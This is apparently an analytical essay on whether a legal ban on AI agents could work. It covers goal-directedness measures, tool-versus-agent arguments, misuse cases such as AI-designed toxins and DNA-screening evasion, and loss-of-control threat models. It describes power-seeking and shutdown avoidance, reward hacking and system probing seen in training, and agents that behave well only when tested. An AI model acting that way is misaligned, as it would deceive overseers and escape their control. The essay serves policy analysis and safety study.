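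The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9, so a car might score much higher in an hour's drive than the general agent does in one large purchase. A law therefore could not simply forbid systems above a certain MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues describe other limits. Investigators must be able to run alternative policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. They must also choose which outcomes to examine. Measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little, because any system that acts deterministically is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. A system can also score misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure. This is a serious gap for the general agent, since an owner who suspects a hidden goal won't know which outcome to test.

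One of their theorems partly helps by showing that when a long-term goal can only be reached through certain intermediate states, a system scores at least as high for pursuing those states as for pursuing the goal. An investigator could therefore find evidence of a system's plan for next week by looking at what it tries to bring about tomorrow.

None of these researchers classified the six test systems. Applied to them, the definitions give roughly these results:

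| Test system | Intelligence, affordances, goals | User's role (level) | Adapts if its actions have different effects | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Narrow; text only; few or none | 1, or off the scale | No | High towards binding, if its designs work |
| Chat assistant | Broad; words only; some | 1 | Perhaps, within a conversation | Depends on the outcome chosen |
| Sandboxed coding agent | Broad; isolated computer; yes | 3 to 5, by setting | Yes | High towards passing tests |
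| Self-driving car | Narrow; road only; yes | 5 | Mostly not | High towards arriving |
| General agent | Broad; very wide; yes | 5 | Yes | High towards profit; could miss a hidden goal |
| Superhuman question-answerer | Very high; its user's own; unknown | 1 by who acts, higher by who plans | Its plans do, its estimates don't | High towards the company's success |

Only the general agent, and to a lesser extent the coding agent, count as agents in every column. The definitions differ most on the question-answerer, which is also among the most capable of the six systems. A protein-design model whose sequences reliably bind would have a high MEG score for the goal of binding, although it only prints sequences. MEG is higher for systems that succeed at difficult tasks, so it tends to rise with competence whether or not the system is dangerous.

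The columns also describe different things. The user's role is a fact about the deployment. Adaptation and MEG both describe behaviour, but adaptation concerns what a system would do if conditions changed, while MEG concerns what it does under the conditions of the test. Bengio and colleagues' three parts of agency combine facts about the model with facts about the deployment.

### Calculating without acting

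The dispute over whether capability requires agency is older than any of these measures. Holden Karnofsky made an early case for tools when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which was far better than he was at planning routes. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick him into taking it.

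Karnofsky described the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely effects, and other actions that would score well. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. Programmers can build the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all software. He expected it to be possible in human-level AI too, though he was not highly confident that intelligence always comes in separable steps.

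In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued that finding good plans and having people check them are both harder than they sound. No program could check every possible action, so what it recommends depends on how it searches. With Rubik's Cube, for example, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on results like these, he wrote, would have to do original research and write its own code. People would also struggle to check its plans. If it recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, nobody could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted.

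Yudkowsky's more troubling argument is that displaying information well already involves choosing actions by their effects, because the system must predict how the user will react and choose its words accordingly. If the designers reward it for accurate forecasts, it might tell a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, and the forecast comes true. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the system may say false things that lead the patient to one. Yudkowsky thought a tool might still be the right choice over an agent, but that making it safe would take the same skills as making a safe agent.

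Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which design is the default for software. Karnofsky thought most software already worked as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix or a trading program places orders in microseconds. Yudkowsky has proved closer to right, since companies have strong commercial reasons to turn their assistants into agents.

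Karnofsky was right that agency can be separated from capability, but in a narrower set of cases than he claimed. His two sets of instructions describe a program with an explicit scoring step, which a programmer can find and redirect. A language model has no such step, and training shapes its reasoning and its explanations together, including any habit of pleasing the reader. Developers can still separate execution from the model by refusing to connect it to anything. This protects people from actions the model might take, but only training can make its answers honest.

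### Services instead of minds

Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute offered another reason to think that capability doesn't need a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do bounded tasks, including developing new services. Together they could do almost anything at a superhuman level, without any one of them pursuing a broad goal. Agents would be one kind of product among others. Even AI that speeds up AI research could consist of specialised tools, with no single system rewriting itself.

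Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that might become superintelligent and stay safe. A translator benefits from knowing a lot about the world, so limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge. If broad knowledge doesn't bring broad goals, lawmakers writing a ban could permit very knowledgeable systems and restrict only the scope of the tasks people give them.

Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's argument about explanations. A designer can reward advice for its actual results, or for the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose treatment A is worth 10 to a patient and treatment B is worth 6, but the patient would accept A only 20 percent of the time and B 90 percent. An adviser rewarded for actual results expects 2 from A and 5.4 from B, so it recommends B. It could raise its expected reward to as much as 10 by frightening the patient into accepting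 A. An adviser rewarded for the value of each treatment if taken would recommend A and gain nothing by pressuring the patient. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, since customers may prefer them.

He doesn't claim the services model is safe in general. The same services could empower people with bad intentions and make dangerous general agents easier to build, and he says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. A tool-only regime is weakest at the level of the whole system, because a company could connect enough services to make something like the general agent even if each service passed any test for tools.

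### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the separation between agency and capability will fail as tasks get longer. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

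He argues that long tasks in the real world are full of surprises. To finish one, a system has to work out what has gone wrong, find a way around it, and return to the same objective. A system that reliably does this already wants something in his sense, so he expects systems to develop wants as they become competent at long tasks. He describes the post as vague and says the point seems almost tautological to him.

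That is also its main weakness. If wanting just means persistent success, the claim is nearly true by definition, but it is little help in judging whether a system has goals that its users didn't give it. If someone asked a language model each day how to get past the latest obstacle and followed its advice for a year, the person and the model together would want the outcome in the behaviourist sense, even though the model might have no objective between questions. Soares's argument is also stronger for running a construction project, which means responding to surprises, than for designing a rocket engine, which may consist mostly of calculations that involve no obstacles in the world.

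*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability, and compares the results with performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One adaptability test correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three other tests at above 0.8. This fits Soares's expectation that systems which cope with obstacles also do well at longer work. But stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything, which could explain the correlations, and the paper calls its results preliminary. The tests also measured how well a system pursues a task that somebody gave it, not whether it has aims of its own.

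The evidence that agency requires knowledge looks firmer than the evidence that knowledge leads to agency. *Robust agents learn causal world models (2024)* describes a simulated doctor who treats patients with hidden diseases. The experimenters changed the population, for instance by curing one disease, and used only the resulting changes in the doctor's treatments to work out how common the diseases were and which caused which. They recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when they let the doctor choose the worse treatment in close cases. So a system that adapts its decisions well to new conditions has, in some form, learned how its environment works. The experiment does not show the reverse, that a system which knows how the world works will start to pursue goals in it, and Scientist AI depends on the reverse being false.

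### Prediction without goals

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI partly to avoid the failures Yudkowsky described. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they would ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. The patient's forecast would then leave out the effect of the patient hearing it. The system also keeps no memory of its own between questions, so it can't carry a goal from one to the next. They plan to separate what people write from what is true, since a model that imitates human text also imitates people who lie or want something.

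In the short term, they would adapt an existing large model to serve as the guardrail. Such a model has learned from human writing and may have inherited human goals, so the assurance is weaker. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch. When they wrote in February 2025, the methods for this had worked only on small, specialised problems, with networks much smaller than those of leading models. Any real system would only approximate the correct answer, and they acknowledge that agency might emerge in the approximation.

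Bengio founded LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, to build the system. A LawZero white paper of February 2026 set out three mechanisms. Researchers rewrite training data to separate facts from opinions, they never reward the system for what happens after it answers, and a neutral estimator checks the ideas of a more creative generator. The second mechanism matters most to the dispute with Yudkowsky, because a system that is never rewarded for consequences has less reason to learn to manipulate people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which developers train to please. These assistants learn to consider the effects of their words, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

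Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero argue that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world should go. LawZero has since published a formal safety case for the idea, announcing it as an argument that a predictive AI has no hidden agenda. The researchers say the argument addresses only one specific risk.

A proof of this kind improves on Karnofsky's intuition because critics can examine its assumptions. It can't show that a large trained system will meet those assumptions, which remains to be shown. In July 2026, when the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, LawZero (2026) said the resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that LawZero could attach to other companies' models. For now, the case that intelligence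 can grow without goals rests mainly on theory, and the most likely early product would supervise agents rather than replace them.

### What follows for a ban

If agency is a matter of degree, lawmakers have to choose a point on the scale, as diplomats did with uranium enrichment. An enrichment limit may be arbitrary, but enrichment has an agreed unit, and a laboratory can measure it from a sample. Agency has no such unit. MEG depends on which outcome investigators choose and how many decisions they count, and a user can change the coding agent's autonomy level with a setting. A regulator could instead limit measurable proxies, such as how long a system may run without approval or how much money it may spend, but companies would design products to stay just under the limits.

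A ban has a different problem if agency comes from how a model is deployed. Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. A programmer can write that loop in an afternoon, whereas a country with a power reactor still has to obtain weapons material and build a bomb. Inspecting a model's weights might show what it could do as an agent, but not whether somebody had turned it into one.

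The rule would then have to apply to operators, as traffic law applies to drivers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest a similar but voluntary scheme, in which an outside body certifies how autonomously an agent behaves. Governments could enforce such a rule against companies that run models on their own servers and can see how customers use them. But once a company has published the weights, anyone can add the loop on their own computer.

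Agency may also come partly from training, which would make a ban easier to enforce. Bengio and colleagues trace some of a model's goals to the way developers tune it, and Kenton and colleagues count the process that creates a system as part of the agent. Large training runs take place in a few companies and leave records, so an inspector could check whether developers had rewarded a model for pursuing objectives over long periods. One proposed legal category, the long-term planning agent, is based on how a system chooses between plans. A ban based on training would miss agents that people build by running a well-behaved model in a loop, but it might catch those with persistent goals of their own.

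The question-answerer would escape most of these rules. It has no tools, runs for a few seconds at a time, and affects the world only when a person chooses to act on its answers. A ban on autonomous action would permit it even if it made every decision in the company. To forbid it, lawmakers would need something like Aguirre's requirement of meaningful human control, and an inspector would have to judge whether the man who follows its plans understands them.

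## Dangerous uses of AI that need no agency

Besides the superhuman question-answerer, a ban on agents would permit many weaker systems that only return text, designs or scores, and people can already use some of these to do serious harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, the system pursues something its makers did not want. Systemic risks arise as AI spreads through an economy or a political system, and they don't require any single system to behave badly. A ban on agents addresses mainly misalignment. The categories overlap, and the paper cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which don't fit neatly into any one category.

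### Harmful molecules and proteins

The best-known case of misuse of design software began as a thought experiment for an arms control conference in Switzerland. The organisers had asked the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software proposed new molecules and penalised toxic ones, and its researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of the molecules, and the researchers did not publish the structures.

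The software had very little agency. It searched for molecules with high scores, so it would count as goal-directed on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but people chose the goal and it could only print a list. In Aguirre's scheme it would belong with AlphaGo.

It is less clear how much danger the list added. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground gives this objection some support. The sect had money, trained chemists and a known agent. It killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have, largely because it made and spread the gas badly. A list of new molecules would not have solved either problem. Such a list might be more useful to a government with competent chemists, but a government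 could also hire people to design molecules.

Protein design raises a similar worry, and the route from design to weapon has a clearer control point, because laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers who screen the orders for dangerous genes. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI software to redesign hazardous proteins so that their sequences changed but their structure, and perhaps their function, did not. The suppliers' screening software did not reliably catch the more than 75,000 variants they generated, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports. The researchers then helped write a patch. With it, the software flagged 97 percent of the variants, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening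 synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

Wittmann and colleagues did not make the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the variants would have worked. James Diggans, one of the researchers and head of biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, told reporters that the company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He thinks the number of people who really attempt misuse may be close to zero. But a supplier can refer only the orders it notices, and the study was about orders its software would have missed.

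The software in this study, like the protein-design model among the six test systems, only proposes sequences, so the obvious point to intervene is when someone orders the DNA. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. Such rules apply in the same way whether a biologist, a chatbot or an autonomous agent designed the sequence, and a ban on agents would add nothing to them in this case.

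### Advice to novices and experts

A chatbot could also help by explaining how to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Their tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group received technical instruction.

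Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks after the trial, and estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that chatbots hurt.

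The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group would succeed. So few people finished that the researchers later calculated the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the models are now more than a year old, so the trial may understate how much current ones would help.

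The chatbots in this trial answered questions, about 23 a day from each participant, and people did everything else. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that the hard part was the manual and visual skills, where a text-based adviser is weakest. If so, taking agency away from the adviser would change little, because the novices lacked skills that an agent running on a computer would also lack.

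The evidence about people who already have the skills comes mostly from developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Mythos 5.1, was published on 1 September and gives the same judgement, with "some uncertainty".

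The trials behind such judgements again involve people using a model. In one Anthropic trial, people used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to write virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary, participants made 4.3 critical errors on average with this model, against 6.6 with an older one, and nobody produced a complete protocol. This trial tested only written work, and in Hong's trial good written advice did not lead to finished laboratory work. Anthropic also ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. The evidence for uplift to experts is therefore weaker than the evidence on novices, but the direction is consistent, since Anthropic has found it harder to rule out CB-2 with each new model.

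### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

Developers already assess this danger separately from the danger of autonomy. In the September card, Anthropic assesses how much Mythos 5.1 could help a person with chemical or biological weapons. Its autonomy evaluations mainly measure how much the model could speed up AI research, and Anthropic rates that risk as low. A further assessment covers alignment, including whether the model might cause catastrophic harm by its own conduct. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise tracked biological and chemical capability separately from cybersecurity and from AI self-improvement.

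Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The two forms differ in which tasks the model will help with and for whom. A law about autonomy would treat them alike, though Mythos 5.1 could give much more help to someone planning a poisoning.

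### Persuasion in a chat window

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the policies and had done about eight hours of paid preparation. After two four-hour training sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

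In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who held a long conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do for a campaign. A single chat would probably do little to change an election, although repeated ones might do more.

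The AI had more agency here than in the biology cases. Its instructions gave it a goal, and it chose words to serve that goal based on what the listener had just written. But it could only reply in turn, and no conversation ran beyond ten exchanges. A law that counted a system as an agent only if it used tools or ran for days would not cover it. A design without goals would not remove the hazard altogether, either. A campaign could ask a system like Scientist AI how likely each of a hundred draft messages is to change a particular reader's mind, and send the best one.

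A rule requiring a person to approve each message might help, whether or not the AI has goals, because reading every message would slow the AI down. The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Claims seemed to persuade people about equally well whether or not they were accurate. A canvasser who pasted in the AI's replies unread would keep most of the volume, but the researchers had disabled pasting.

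### A person who approves targets

Armies also cite approval by a person as the safeguard when they use AI to recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence.

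If the officers' account is right, the system had little agency, since it scored people and an officer made each decision. Yet at 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. A ban on autonomous weapons would permit this arrangement because a human authorises every strike. Aguirre's standard of meaningful human control would probably forbid it, because that standard requires the person to know enough to decide. He names life-and-death decisions among those that people should not automate inappropriately.

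### Harm with no single culprit

In the cases so far, somebody intends or at least accepts the result. Predictions can also cause harm that nobody intends, because people respond to them. A navigation app that finds the quickest route can send thousands of drivers down the same side street and jam it.

The problem is worse when a prediction can make itself true, as it did for Yudkowsky's patient. Suppose a bank is shaky. If a trusted AI publishes a 20 percent chance of failure, most depositors stay, and the bank does fail with a probability of 20 percent. If the AI publishes 99 percent, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with a probability of 99 percent. Both forecasts are accurate once published. But a standard way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the two forecasts don't score equally well on average:

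$$0.2\ln 0.2+0.8\ln 0.8\approx-0.50 \qquad\qquad 0.99\ln 0.99+0.01\ln 0.01\approx-0.06$$

Scores closer to zero are better, so the forecast that ruins the bank gets the best score. Rewarding published forecasts this way in training would push the system towards predicting disaster, even though its designers asked only for accuracy and gave it no goal concerning banks.

Bengio and colleagues' design removes that pressure, because its forecasts leave out their own influence. The honest forecast would then be 20 percent, but depositors may decide that risk is too high and start a run. No change to the forecaster can prevent this, since the harm depends on who publishes the number and who reads it. Central banks have the same problem with their staff's forecasts and handle it by controlling publication.

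In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger harm without a culprit. They note that institutions serve people partly because they need people. States depend on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, companies depend on workers and customers, and culture depends on human makers and audiences. As AI replaces human work and judgement in each area, that dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to push back by striking, voting or taking their money elsewhere. Competition encourages every company and government to continue, because those that keep people in slower, more expensive roles fall behind. The areas also affect each other. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on shaping laws and public opinion. In the end, people could permanently lose influence over the institutions that govern them without any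 AI system seizing power.

The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that voters and governments would fail to change course while they still could. It also depends on agency more than it first appears to. A company that only has tools still needs staff to use them, and those staff keep some bargaining power. Replacing them entirely would usually take systems that can do a whole job on their own, so a tool-only regime would probably slow the process, but it would not stop it, since one person with good tools may do the work of ten. Aguirre himself expects large job losses over a period of years even if nobody builds full AGI.

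### The reply from the tool-only side

Supporters of tool-only rules can accept most of this and still defend a ban on highly capable agents. When someone uses a tool to do harm, the authorities can deter, catch and punish that person, but they can't do the same to an AI system acting for itself. A person also has limited money, time and materials, whereas an agent out of control might copy itself and keep acquiring resources, so the harm it did would not be limited in the same way. Finally, a rule can be worth having without preventing every harm. The nuclear treaties leave reactor accidents and stolen radioactive material to other laws, and people don't treat that as a reason to legalise nuclear weapons.

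In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre describes four classes of risk that would remain with tool AI and proposes separate measures for each.

| Risk that remains with tools | Examples | Aguirre's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ability in anyone's hands | Help with chemical weapons that once took a hired team | Improved safeguards and managed access; strong limits on what developers may release publicly |
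| Machines that imitate people | Scams, deepfakes, damage to public debate | Laws against impersonation, liability for developers, watermarks, ways to trace information to its source |
| Automation | Lost jobs, inequality, AI in court rulings or life-and-death decisions | Universal basic income or assets, royalties for people whose data trains AI, extensions of existing law |
| Personalised persuasion | Addictive content, manipulation by commercial assistants | Rules on privacy, data and manipulation; assistants with a duty of loyalty to the user |

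The reply is fairly strong for fraud and political manipulation. The people responsible usually want money or office, so fines and prison matter to them, and a manipulation campaign has to be visible to voters to work. The reply is weaker for target recommendation, where the person who approves a strike may work for the same government that would have to prosecute. Its first two parts don't apply at all to gradual disempowerment, because nobody is committing an offence and the harm comes from the combined choices of millions of people. That leaves the proposal for separate measures, and Aguirre's would require governments to redistribute income on a scale few have tried.

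Mass-casualty weapons are the hardest case for the reply. Deterrence works badly on attackers who expect to die or think that nobody will trace the attack, and punishing them after an epidemic does not undo the deaths. Limited means still constrain chemical attacks somewhat, because an attacker needs a large quantity and a way to spread it, as Aum Shinrikyo found. They constrain an attack with a contagious pathogen much less, because the pathogen multiplies without further help, so a few people could cause harm far beyond their means.

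The need for skilled accomplices has so far been the public's main protection. Aguirre observes that a rich person could already hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly criminal. Any of them might refuse or call the police. He describes the danger of AI here as high capability combined with high loyalty, available to almost anyone. A tool provides both, since it can know what the chemists know and has no conscience, so it will refuse only if its developer has trained it to. A more independent assistant might even be safer in this one respect, if it used that independence to refuse.

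The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much practical skill a person still needs to turn advice into a working weapon. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that in mid-2025 novices still needed a great deal. A few months earlier, Aguirre had judged the remaining risks "probably manageable" so long as tools stayed comparable in power to the most advanced systems of that time. Anthropic now believes that its models could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon, and it can only just rule out more than that. Even a modest effect, such as chatbots making success 1.4 times as likely, would matter greatly for a crime that could kill millions, though it would hardly matter for one with a handful of victims.

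Aguirre largely concedes the point in the measures he proposes. He says that once developers release a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its built-in safeguards, and he compares the restrictions he wants on public release to those on details of nuclear weapons. These restrictions would apply to passive models as well as agents, because the danger of such a release comes from the knowledge in the weights. To guard against biological weapons, a tool-only regime would need a second prohibition of this kind and controls on physical steps such as DNA orders, neither of which would refer to agency.

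## Dangers that depend on agency

Screening DNA orders and restricting published weights can stop some people from misusing AI. Neither would do much about an AI system that pursues a goal its makers never intended and resists their attempts to stop it. Researchers call this loss of control, and it is the main reason for aiming a ban at agency.

The argument that an AI system could escape human control has three premises. First, a capable system has reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. Second, developers can't yet reliably give a system the goals they want or check which goals it has. Third, when a system acts for itself, there is no human wrongdoer for the authorities to deter. The argument also assumes that the system can overcome human opposition, so it doesn't apply to a bidding bot.

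### Resources and survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot whose only goal is to win at chess will resist shutdown and try to break into other machines unless its designers take special care. It can't win while it is off, and it would win more often with more computing power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed several things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, having better technology and holding more resources. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, so we should not expect a system to give up a foolish goal because it is highly intelligent.

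Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agents live in a simplified world with a fixed number of situations, each worth a certain reward, and actions that lead from one situation to another. They define the power of a situation s as the average reward that a perfect planner could collect from then on, taken over many possible sets of rewards:

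$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Here R assigns a reward to every situation, V*_R(s) is the most the planner can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for s itself, which the planner gets no matter what it does next. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

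Suppose an agent can either enter an "off" state permanently or stay on and settle in one of three other states. If the four rewards are random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that cares about the long run avoids the off state three times in four. With 99 other states, it avoids the off state 99 times in 100. The theorem extends to more complicated worlds, where staying on is at least as good as shutdown under most assignments of reward if it leaves open a copy of every option that shutdown leaves open, plus others.

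The weak point is "most", which counts every assignment of rewards as equally likely. Developers do not pick goals at random, and they could give shutdown a high reward, although an agent that valued shutdown above everything else would switch itself off at once. The theorem also assumes agents that know exactly how their world works and always find the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many imperfect planners, but neither paper shows what goals a real system will have after training. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards shape a system's habits, and that the trained system need not have reward as its goal.

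Bostrom's list has also had a mixed reception among philosophers. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine it and found that a rational agent leans towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, even if those desires are chosen at random. He found no general lean towards the other items, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

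Many tasks are also too small for the argument to apply. An agent that has until five o'clock to book a flight could improve its chances by taking over the airline, but the attempt would be difficult and would probably fail. The premise is most persuasive for an agent with an open-ended goal, a long time to pursue it and a good chance of taking control without being stopped. The general agent among the six test systems, whose owner wants profits and reads a report once a week, fits that description much better than the coding agent.

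### Goals the developers did not intend

Developers shape a system's goals by rewarding what it does, but they may reward behaviour they did not want. In an example from its own training runs, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software that the agent could query but not see. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Attempts to probe the computer systems around the task had also become more common in one of those runs.

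The best objection to the premise is that cheating on a test is very different from wanting power. Most of the cheating OpenAI found consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of the software. The models were also very open in their chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting, about trying to deceive the automatic marker, so anyone who read the reasoning could have seen the attempts.

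This shows that developers can check a goal when they know what to look for. But OpenAI searched mostly after the intrusion, and says that its searches improved "with the benefit of hindsight". It has fixed the vast majority of the shortcuts it has seen, but some still get through, and it expects the problem to persist as training tasks become more complex. The premise holds if developers sometimes fail and do not notice in time.

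### People whom the law can still reach

Authorities can still punish the company that built an AI system or the person who set it running. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has good reason to contain its agents. After the July intrusion, OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems at what it calls "great cost", including delays to its most advanced research. People can also stop an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ended all the runs in one troubled test within an hour of an alert.

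This reply works for harms that people notice and can repair. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company, so the threat of punishment could only affect how carefully the staff watched them. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity inside the research network. They traced it to a test run and decided they did not need to stop it. Stricter liability might have made them more cautious, but after a permanent loss of control nobody would be able to enforce it.

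### Testing an agent that can recognise a test

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that inspectors could not count on a capable long-term planning agent to behave the same way in tests as in use. Such an agent prefers one plan to another because it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long time. Inspectors can rely on crash tests of cars because a car can't tell a test from the road.

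In Cohen and colleagues' main example, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the people who run it can withhold the reward. A capable enough agent could secure its reward for good by taking control away from those people. An inspector could test whether it would, but if the test offers no real chance to take control, the agent may notice this and behave well until a real chance comes. Offering a real chance would risk the loss of control that the test is meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing can't establish the safety of such an agent, and that governments should not permit developers to build one that is sufficiently capable.

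The argument assumes that the agent is very good at spotting tests. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 10 percent chance that an agent would take control if it could. If such an agent recognises every test, the figure stays at 10 percent however many clean results she gets. If it overlooks one test in a hundred, independently each time, and misbehaves there, then 100 clean results lower the figure to about 4 percent and 500 lower it to less than 0.1 percent. Testing would then be very useful if she could seal the test environment. But a more capable agent should make fewer of the mistakes that testing relies on, so testing would become less useful as the danger grew.

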